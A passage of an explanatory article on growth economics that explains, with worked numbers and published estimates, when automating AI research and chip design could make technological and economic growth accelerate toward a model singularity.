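# How automating research strengthens feedback loops, and when the result is explosive growth

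## Growth, research and feedback: the ideas needed

In growth economics, research improves technology, which lets the same people and machines produce more. Until recently people did practically all of this research. AI systems now do part of it, including part of the research that leads to better AI systems, so the results of one round of research help carry out the next, forming a feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an economy with several connected fields of research. In the model, raising the automated share of research strengthens two kinds of feedback loop, which can rapidly change the path of growth. In the technological loop, progress in a field speeds up research there and in other fields, while in the economic loop, higher output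 pays for more research. When software research is fully automated and 5% of research elsewhere is automated, growth goes to infinity within six years in the paper's simulation.

The question is now practical because AI companies already run part of the feedback loop. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 working days of AI-agent runtime for every human working day in its research organisation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and adds that runtime does not measure effective research labour and that people still steer the work.

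### Good's inference

The argument that machines designing machines must lead to runaway progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought this point was obvious but widely missed, even by highly intelligent people. His example was B. V. Bowden's remark on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way.

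Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine may be a better designer than the last while the next improvement gets harder to find, and his argument doesn't establish whether design ability or difficulty grows faster. Suppose each machine is 10% better at design than its predecessor, and the first improvement takes a year. If every further improvement needs 20% more design work than the one before, the second takes 1.20/1.10 years, or about 1.09, and the tenth takes more than two. The machines keep improving, but at longer and longer intervals. If each improvement needs only 5% more work, the intervals shrink to 0.95 years, then 0.91, and so on, so that infinitely many improvements fit into 22 years. Good's premise is true in both cases, but only the second is an explosion.

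### The idea production function

Economists ran into the same issue with ordinary human research. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the records of industrialised countries contradict this, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, now usually called the idea production function, is the starting point for most of the recent work on AI:

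rate of progress = δ × (research effort)^λ × (level of technology)^(1−β)

The rate of progress is how much the level of technology rises in a year. Research effort is, in the simplest case, the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures parallel returns, or how much faster research goes when more of it happens at the same time. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

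The exponent β (beta) stands for diminishing returns: how quickly further progress gets harder as a field advances. Its role is easiest to see after dividing both sides by the level of technology, which turns the rate of progress into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

If β were 0, a constant number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth forever. At β = 1, every doubling of the technology halves their growth rate, and at β = 3 it cuts the rate to an eighth. When β is between 0 and 1, better technology still helps researchers add more in absolute terms than their predecessors did, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.

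When λ = 1 and β = 1, a fixed research workforce adds the same amount to technology each year, so the growth rate falls. For example, if 1,000 researchers add 4 points a year to a technology level of 100, growth starts at 4% a year. It falls to 2% after 25 years, when the level reaches 200, and to 1% after 75 years, when the level reaches 400. A smaller β reduces the slowdown but doesn't remove it. At β = 0.5, technology rises with the square of time, which is faster than linear growth but slower than any exponential. Ord (2026) concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, in general, the equation rules out exponential or faster growth when research labour is constant.

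If the workforce instead grows by 2% a year, technology at first grows faster, at 4%. The number of researchers per unit of technology therefore falls, and technology growth slows until it settles at 2%. This is a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at its own constant rate. In general, technology on such a path grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares this to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, because research effort must keep growing to hold the growth rate of knowledge steady. If the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate, technology approaches a ceiling.

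The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times a technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Data on steady growth give a rough estimate of it. Between 1971 and 2010 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), or roughly 20 times, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5, and with λ = 1 it makes β about 0.2, the value Jones reports. For the productivity of the whole US economy, Jones puts β at about 3, again with λ = 1, so r is only about a third. Ideas have been getting harder to find in both cases, but r is about 15 times higher for chips, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether AI research has a high r like chips or a low one like the whole economy.

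These examples don't yet contain a feedback loop, because the researchers come from a population that grows for reasons outside the equation. AI changes this because the technology can itself supply the research effort. Ord models AI research labour as the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI software uses it, so doubling the efficiency also doubles the workforce. Research effort then rises with the level of technology, and growth can accelerate if r is greater than one.

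### Four paths that "faster growth" can mean

The table shows an index of technology or output that starts at 100 in year 0 and grows by 2% a year if nothing changes. The paths are illustrative, and growth compounds continuously.

| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 122 | 149 | 182 | 223 | 272 | 2% throughout |
| One-time gain | 183 | 224 | 273 | 334 | 408 | about 6% for ten years, then 2% |
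| Permanently higher constant rate | 149 | 223 | 332 | 495 | 739 | 4% throughout |
| Superexponential, no singularity | 133 | 238 | 754 | 7,580 | 767,000 | starts at 2%, doubles every ten years |
| Explosive | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 | infinite | starts at 2%, rises in proportion to the index |

A one-time gain raises the index permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. In the idea production function, if the number of researchers doubles once and then grows at its old rate, growth jumps, then falls back as the easier ideas run out. The fall can take a very long time. Jones attributes more than 80% of US growth per person since 1950 to rising education, better matching of people to jobs and a rising share of people in research. None of these can continue forever, and without them the model's long-run growth rate is 0.3% a year, compared with the roughly 2% that the country has recorded.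 Seventy years of growth can therefore come mostly from one-time gains, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a new growth regime from a few good years.

In Jones's model, the growth rate rises permanently only if research effort grows faster and keeps doing so, or if r rises. Growth is then faster but still exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

Superexponential growth means the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. It need not reach infinity at a finite date, though many discussions treat the two as the same thing. The two bottom rows of the table show the difference. The path without a singularity is ahead of the explosive one from the start and is fifteen times higher by year 40. The explosive path overtakes it only in the last two or three days of year 50.

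The two paths differ in whether their doubling times add up to a finite number. On the explosive path the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and the infinite series sums to 50 years. On the other path the first four doublings take about 17.7, 7.7, 5.0 and 3.7 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n, and such a series has no finite sum. The index eventually passes any given level but never becomes infinite. Ord gives the test in general form. If technology at level A progresses at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), and the model has a singularity if these times, added up from today's level to infinity, have a finite sum.

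In the most common models, progress is proportional to some power of the level of technology, A^(1+ε). Any ε above zero then gives a singularity, and Li and colleagues calculate the time until it arrives as 1/(ε × the starting growth rate). The table's explosive row has ε = 1 and a starting rate of 2%, so the singularity comes after 1/0.02 = 50 years. Superexponential growth always ends in a singularity in these models, but that result depends on the assumed form. If progress is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is doubly exponential, as in the table's fourth row, and stays finite. Ord thinks this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that the range between exponential and explosive growth is narrow in continuous equations, though it is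 much wider when each turn of the loop takes time.

Some authors use "explosive" to describe speed alone. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) mean growth about ten times faster than is typical of today's advanced economies. Their threshold is met when real world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. By this standard, steady growth of 35% a year would be explosive even though it never accelerates. If the index in the table is world output, the path without a singularity would meet the threshold around year 38, and the path with one only around year 47. Here "explosive" means growth that leads to a singularity, except when discussing a source that uses the word differently.

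### What a singularity in a model means

World population growth accelerated for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). More people farmed more land and thought of better ways to farm, which fed still more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola, the curve of explosive growth, to two thousand years of population data. The fitted curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li and colleagues recount.

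A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that world population was still finite. The hyperbola still described most of those two thousand years better than a constant growth rate would have, since a constant rate implies that every doubling takes the same amount of time. But it had no term for the fall in population growth that Jones traces in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965.

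Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity at some date, an effect missing from the model must take over before then. Physicists interpret singularities in their equations similarly. Exponential models have a milder version of this problem. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of room, so their full growth curve is S-shaped. A hyperbolic model will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential one would, but not necessarily at a lower level. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the hyperbolic model could be right about nearly all of the growth and wrong only about the end.

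So the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation gives a latest date by which their equations must have stopped describing the economy. It is not a forecast of infinite output within six years. Growth might level off well before then, after modest gains, or only after technology has improved a millionfold, and we can't tell which from the simulated singularity alone.

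## When one self-improving loop accelerates

The simplest self-improving loop involves one technology, AI software. AI systems do all the research on it, running on a fixed stock of chips. As in Ord's model, research effort is computing power multiplied by software quality, which is the amount of research done per unit of computing power. Better software may let more AI researchers run on the same chips or make each one more productive, and this simple model treats the two as equivalent.

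With C for computing power and A for software quality, research effort is C × A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ ÷ A^β = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now raises the growth rate by supplying more research effort (λ) and lowers it because the easier improvements are already gone (β). Since δ and C don't change, growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, slows if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal. The loop therefore accelerates exactly when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Because progress is proportional to a power of A, any acceleration ends in a singularity if the equation continues to hold.

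Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ = 1. If β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. Successive doublings take about 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months. If β = 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first three take 12, 24 and 48 months. The software is eight times better after seven years and continues to improve without limit, but progress keeps slowing.

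Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson count research papers instead in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the series reaches a singularity after 8 months.

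The workforce doubles each time in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last. The value of r is about 0.6 if the work triples with each doubling and about 1.7 if it grows by half.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition as a sum of two feedback loops. In the first, the existing level of technology affects how much researchers add to it in a year, with strength 1 − β. In the second, better software supplies more research effort, with strength λ in the simple case. Each strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which yearly progress rises through that loop when software quality rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the sum, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1, which again means that λ exceeds β. Suppose β = 0.5 and λ = 1. With a constant number of human researchers,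 only the first loop operates, and its strength of 0.5 is too low for growth to accelerate. Handing the research to AI adds the second loop and raises the sum to 1.5.

### Estimating r from past research

The ratio r describes human research as well, so economists can estimate it before AI takes over. On a balanced growth path, effort^λ and A^β must grow equally fast to keep the growth rate of technology constant, which gives

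r = λ/β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

If research effort grows by 10% a year and the technology by 20%, r is 2.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of growth across industries, products and firms. They usually measure research effort as spending on research divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. With λ set to 1, their results give the values of r already mentioned, about 0.32 for the US economy (from a β of 3.1) and about 5 for chips. In the long run, doubling research effort therefore raises the economy's productivity by about a quarter and multiplies chip density by about 32.

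That paper's title can mislead here. Ideas for improving chips have also been getting harder to find, but a self-improving loop with the same r as chips would still accelerate strongly.

The formula holds only on a balanced growth path, and real data are often far from one. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues followed 1,712 listed US firms over two decades. Research effort grew by 6.8% a year while sales growth per effective researcher fell by 13.6% a year, so the growth rate of sales was shrinking by roughly 7% a year. When growth is slowing, dividing one growth rate by the other overstates r. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1. If effort grows by 20% a year and technology by 30%, the division gives 1.5, even though technology growth is falling toward 20%.

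Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, deal with this by fitting the idea production function to a whole data series, with a random term for the jumps and setbacks in real progress. One of their cases is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured how much the computing power it needed to play at a given strength fell between 2013 and 2024. They estimate r at about 0.8, lower than simple division gives.

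Forethought lists similar estimates for four other kinds of software by Epoch AI, the research group that Erdil and colleagues belonged to. The most relevant to frontier AI is image recognition, for which Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. The central estimate of r is 1.4, but the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which doesn't rule out a fizzle. The last column of the table shows how long each doubling would take relative to the one before in a self-improving loop with that r and λ = 1.

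| Field | Source of the estimate | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, productivity | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| Chess engines | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Frontier AI training | Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | Epoch AI, in Forethought | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI, in Forethought | 1.4 | 0.82 |
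| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | Epoch AI, in Forethought | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Epoch AI, in Forethought | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Computer chips, transistor density | Bloom and colleagues | 5 | 0.57 |

*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes r = 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues as a typical value for software and splits it into λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32. The data mainly constrain the ratio of λ to β, and *GATE* allows β to be uncertain by about a factor of ten. The split affects how fast the loop accelerates, but not whether it does. If the first doubling takes 12 months, these values lead to a singularity after about 18.5 years. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is still 1.25, but the singularity comes in less than 8 years.

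Forethought's own best guess for r is 1 to 4, higher than most of the software estimates. Part of the difference comes from two adjustments. The first is for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (extra training for a particular role) and scaffolding (surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps). These improvements multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and Forethought thinks counting them could raise r by up to a factor of two. The second is for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss and which could plausibly double r again. Both factors are judgements with no measurement behind them, and they are large enough to move an estimate across the threshold.

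Forethought also looks at algorithms of all kinds. A survey found that the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which Forethought says to take with "an especially large grain of salt". One reason for doubt is that nearly half of the families in the survey hardly improved at all. The median family was just above that group, so a slightly different sample could have put r close to zero.

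### The newest estimate, for frontier AI

The September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues uses data on the companies that build the largest models. It counts three research inputs: staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI agents that help with the research. Total effort grows at the average of the three inputs' growth rates, each weighted by that input's share of spending. The weights rely on the standard result that a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity.

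Staff and chips have each been roughly tripling every year, so the paper assumes research effort has too. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic progress lets developers train a model to a given level with a third as much computing power each year. Converting both factors of three to continuous growth rates gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, exactly the threshold.

That agreement is partly luck, because the measure of progress is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.5-fold, for the main training stage of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a frontier model. With the same growth in effort, the lowest estimate would make r about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. Of two estimates in between, 2.5-fold would make r about 0.8 and 3.5-fold about 1.1.

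Uncertainty about staff growth matters much less. Estimates range from twofold to threefold a year. If a third of spending goes to people and the rest to chips, which grow 3.3-fold a year, r falls only from about 1.07 to about 0.95 across that range.

The third input could matter more. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave agents out of their figure for effort because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the budget goes to them. If that share is now substantial, effort is growing faster than threefold a year. An efficiency trend estimated in 2024 is too old to show how progress responded to the increased use of agents. The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable as AI takes on more of the research, which is also when the value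 of r matters most.

### Inputs that the estimates leave out

An estimate of r depends on counting the right research, and it is often unclear what to include. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because they didn't know how to add up the research into electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it. The same difficulty arises with AI software, because its progress draws on academic research, methods from neighbouring fields and better chips, and a count of researchers in one field leaves these out.

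The bias can go either way. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow count of its researchers grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Suppose a technology doubles ten times while the number of specialists also doubles ten times, but the wider field that supplies many of their ideas doubles only four times. The narrow count gives an r of 1 and the broad one 2.5. Leaving out a fast-growing input, by contrast, overstates r. If better chips made much of the progress possible, for example, counting only people attributes the chips' contribution to them.

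Data may be another missing input. Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. If that spending has grown faster than the inputs included in the estimates, r is lower than estimated.

Progress is also hard to reduce to a single number. An improvement may save more computing power on large problems than on small ones, or help on one benchmark and not on others. The whole-economy figure has this weakness too, because productivity is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so it depends on how output and inputs are measured. For China between 1978 and 2004, one set of data implies productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another implies almost none. With the same research effort, the first would give a substantial r and the second an r near zero.

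Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). They report that often no available measure passes. A measure can fail even if research effort matters, because effort and technology both tend to grow smoothly, so a short series contains little information about how one affects the other. The numbers in the table are better than nothing, but differences of a few tenths around 1 mean little.

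### Counting computing power as a research input

Even an accurate estimate of r would have to be compared with the right threshold, which is 1 only if doubling software quality doubles research effort. Under a more general condition given by Cunningham and colleagues, r multiplied by the percentage by which effort rises when software quality rises by 1% must exceed 1. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and hardware is fixed in the simple loop.

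Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing AI models. Suppose labour has the same weight in research effort and computing power for experiments has the other two thirds. Doubling the AI workforce while experiments stay constant then raises effort by only 26%, and r must exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate. Equivalently, the threshold can stay at 1 if r is divided by three, which turns estimates of 1.2 and 1.8 into 0.4 and 0.6. Among the software estimates in the table, only the one for logical formulas still exceeds the threshold. How easily AI labour can replace experiments is disputed, and if it can't replace them at all, even a very high r wouldn't be enough.

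Forethought replies that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If doubling software quality also doubles the number of useful experiments on the same chips, total effort doubles and the threshold returns to 1. If the number rises by only 41%, the threshold is 1.5.

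The dispute is therefore partly about how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn from it. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of its computing power, and Forethought takes this as a sign that small experiments can often replace large ones. Better planning and fewer bugs could also make each run more useful. But in the past researchers had more hardware every year, and they may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale. If hardware stayed fixed, the easy improvements would run out. After weighing these arguments, Forethought lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

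Some evidence suggests that software progress has depended on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of the main training stage improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold for small models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a model's capabilities equal its training computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A measures the quality of the software. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until more hardware is built. Better software would then stop producing better AI researchers, which would stop the feedback loop.

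Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Companies with growing hardware have had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at small scale, which may be why they have found few. AI researchers with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data can't show whether few such algorithms exist or companies just weren't interested in finding them.

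The best available estimates put r for AI software at around 1, but the threshold for acceleration on fixed hardware could be anywhere from 1 to 3 or more. Software alone could still produce an acceleration, but the estimates of r support this less than a simple comparison with 1 suggests. The case for acceleration is stronger if hardware keeps growing, as it is now.

### From chess engines and human researchers to frontier AI

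Chess appears in this debate mainly because it has good data. Stockfish's goal never changes, and its developers can score each new version by playing games. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, keep adding to what they want a model to do, and many of those abilities are hard to score. Stockfish also made its largest single jump in 2020, when it adopted neural networks, a method that came from outside chess programming. An estimate that counts only the work of chess programmers attributes that jump to their effort.

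The table suggests a more general problem with borrowing r from another field, because the software estimates run from 0.8 to 3.5 and the theory gives no way to tell which field frontier AI most resembles. Image recognition is closest in method, since it also relies on training neural networks. But most of the measurements for AI are of the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the simple loop depends on the computing power needed to run one. A company can use more efficient training to build a larger and more capable system, but the simple loop assumes that the new system does as much research as twice the number of old researchers.

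The value of r can also change over time within one field. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per publication rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas got easier to find before they got harder. AI research could follow a similar course, in which case an estimate of r from its early years would be too high for later ones. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero on fixed hardware, as software approaches the physical limit of what the chips can do. But it sees no reason why that limit should lie just above the first systems able to do all AI research, because human intelligence is unlikely to be close to the maximum.

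These estimates come from research done mainly by people. To apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human and AI work combine into a single quantity of research effort, which affects progress in the same way whoever supplies it. This is fairly plausible for β, since the remaining improvements are the same whoever looks for them. It is less plausible for λ. Copies of one AI model may try the same ideas, which would lower λ, but they may also share results faster than people do, which would raise it.

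Some direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In July 2026 it compared people and AI agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors estimated that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, because the agents quickly collect the easy improvements and then find little more.

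This suggests that λ is lower for today's agents than for people, at least on this kind of task. The difference could determine whether the loop accelerates. With β = 0.5, human researchers with λ = 0.8 would have an r of 1.6, but AI researchers with λ = 0.4 would have an r of only 0.8. However, the agents' curve in the METR result comes from a single run, and it shows what happens when one fixed model keeps searching. In a self-improving loop, each round of research produces a better model, which might find improvements that its predecessor missed.

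The least understood part of the simple loop is how much more research a better model does. The loop treats doubling software quality as doubling the workforce, but a more capable researcher isn't equivalent to two less capable ones. Some problems may be out of reach for any number of weaker researchers. If making training twice as efficient produced models that did four times as much research, the threshold for r would fall to 0.5. If they did only 41% more, it would rise to 2. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how research effort responds to AI capabilities, because existing productivity studies don't report the gain for a given improvement in the model.

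## How separate feedback loops reinforce one another

Software alone looked like a marginal case for explosive growth partly because the analysis held chips fixed. In practice, chips also improve, AI helps design them, and the money AI earns buys more of them. Together, these feedback loops can produce explosive growth even if each would fade on its own.

### Software and chips

Take two technologies, AI software of quality A and AI chips of quality H, where H is the computing power of one chip. Better chips speed up software research, because the same number of chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Better software speeds up chip research if AI does some of the design work. The two growth rates are then

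growth rate of A = a × H^p ÷ A^m

growth rate of H = b × A^q ÷ H^n

The constants a and b cover everything that doesn't change, including the number of human researchers. The exponents p and q are the cross-effects. If p is 0.8, chips that are 1% better raise the growth rate of software by 0.8%, for example from 10% to 10.08% a year. The exponents m and n are net diminishing returns, meaning β minus any help a field gives to its own research. For the self-improving software loop, m is β − λ. If m and n are both positive, progress in either field would slow if the other stopped improving.

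Suppose chips improve by 1% a year. Software growth is steady only if A^m rises as fast as H^p, so software settles at p/m % a year. By the same reasoning, software growth of 1% a year supports chip growth of q/n % a year. The original 1% therefore comes back to chips as (p/m) × (q/n) %. If that is more than 1%, both growth rates keep climbing, which gives the explosion condition

p × q > m × n

The product of the cross-effects must exceed the product of the diminishing returns.

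Suppose m = 0.5, n = 0.8, p = 0.8 and q = 0.6. The product of the cross-effects is 0.48 and the product of the diminishing returns is 0.40, so this case is just above the threshold. Chip growth of 10% a year supports software growth of 16%, which supports chip growth of 12%. If software starts at 50% growth a year and chips at about 34%, both growth rates double within 20 years and become infinite after 40.

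If q is lowered to 0.4, better software helps chip designers less. The cross-effects then multiply to only 0.32, and chip growth of 10% leads, through software, to chip growth of only 8%. If software again starts at 50% growth a year and chips at about 28%, software's growth rate falls to 25% after 40 years and keeps falling.

In the explosive case, q is smaller than n, so the link from software to chips is weak by itself, but the stronger link in the other direction makes up for it. If either link is zero, the product is zero and there is no joint loop.

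The condition gets simpler if AI does all the research in both fields. Research effort in each field is then the number of chips multiplied by A and H, so each cross-effect equals that field's λ and each net diminishing return is β − λ. Substituting these into the condition and cancelling leaves

r for software + r for chips > 1

Values of 0.6 and 0.5 would each be too low alone, but their sum is 1.1.

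Forethought uses this addition rule and roughly estimates r at 1.2 for software and 4 for chip technology. For chips, it starts from the historical value of about 5, reduces this to 3 to count only the contribution of human thinking, doubles it because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, and then lowers it to 4 because ideas will get harder to find. Some of these steps are judgements, as with the software estimate, but even if the chip estimate were three times too high, r would still exceed 1.

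Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 75% for the two together. If the first two chances were independent, at least one loop would accelerate by itself about 82% of the time, even before counting cases where two weak loops combine. The 75% estimate makes sense if the loops' strengths are correlated, as Forethought argues. For example, if more intelligence turns out to help little with research, all the loops are weak. The estimates also assume that AI has fully taken over the research and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere.

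### AI-assisted chip design

A small version of the software–chip loop already exists at Google, where AI helps design the chips that run the company's AI services. An AI system called AlphaChip decides where to place the components of chips, including Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes how the system trains first on blocks from earlier TPU generations, such as memory controllers, and then lays out blocks for the current one. AlphaChip has supplied more of the floorplan with each generation.

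This shows that both links exist, but not that they are strong. Layout is only one stage of chip design, and AlphaChip is a specialised system that doesn't choose a chip's architecture or improve the manufacturing process. To estimate q, we would need to know how much faster chips improve when the software gets better, which AlphaChip's growing share of the floorplan doesn't measure.

AI has since moved into other stages. In September 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, a design for an AI chip for robots, drones and similar devices. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced and verified the design in less than two weeks, according to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. AI models running on Redwood then found improvements to Redwood itself, completing the feedback loop on a small scale. So far the design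 runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. From measurements on that FPGA, the company projects that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a competing Nvidia product.

Larger companies are also designing chips faster. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares this with a usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months. A shorter cycle lets the feedback loop repeat more often, though it doesn't necessarily make the improvement in each cycle larger.

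### When output pays for research

The economic loop can run even if AI doesn't improve its own code. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. The revenue pays for more chips, which earn more revenue. 80,000 Hours sees signs of this already, since the computing power of frontier AI companies has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But investors also pay for chips, so these growth rates alone don't show how much of the new computing power was bought with revenue.

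When the machines also do research, the loop affects technology. The simplest model has one technology level for the whole economy, again written A, a stock of capital K (machines, buildings and computers) and a fixed number of people L:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

growth rate of A = c × K^γ ÷ A^β

The exponent α is capital's share in production and γ is its share in research. A constant fraction of output goes into new capital.

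Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1%, and investment eventually raises capital by 1% as well. With α = 0.4, the extra capital adds another 0.4% to output, which pays for 0.4% more capital, and so on. The series 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … sums to 1/(1−α), or about 1.67, so capital ends up 1.67% higher. This raises research effort by γ times that amount, and diminishing returns divide the resulting gain in technology by β. The initial 1% comes back as γ ÷ [β × (1−α)] %. Growth explodes if that is more than 1%, which requires

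β × (1−α) < γ

Davidson and colleagues use β = 3.1, a labour share (1−α) of 0.6 and γ = 0.1 for today's economy. The left side is then 1.86 and the right side 0.1, so the economy falls short of the condition by a factor of almost 19. A 1% improvement in technology leads, through the loop, to a further improvement of about 0.05%. Automating research alone wouldn't be enough in this model either, because the share γ can't exceed 1, which is still well below 1.86.

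The loop is weak because people are essential to both equations and their number doesn't rise with output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* says labour is probably the only major input that an economy can't increase in step with its output. Higher output used to lead to more people, which is how *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains the long acceleration of world growth. Machines that replace workers would restore this loop, because higher output can pay for more machines.

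In the formula, this happens as α approaches 1, because the left side shrinks toward zero and even a small γ is enough. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if machines do all the work of production, they can make more of themselves. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the same idea in terms of money, with growth exploding when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

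### The 2017 model of Aghion, Jones and Jones

The one-sector condition appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which covers four ways in which AI could make growth accelerate. If machines produce all goods while technology keeps improving steadily, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. If machines do all the research instead, the model has a singularity, provided that β is below 1. The estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1, far above that threshold.

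Their third example needs no complete automation. It combines capital and ideas in the same way as the model above, with one extra parameter, σ, for the strength of technology's effect on output. In the notation used here, growth explodes if

[σ ÷ (1−α)] × [γ ÷ β] > 1

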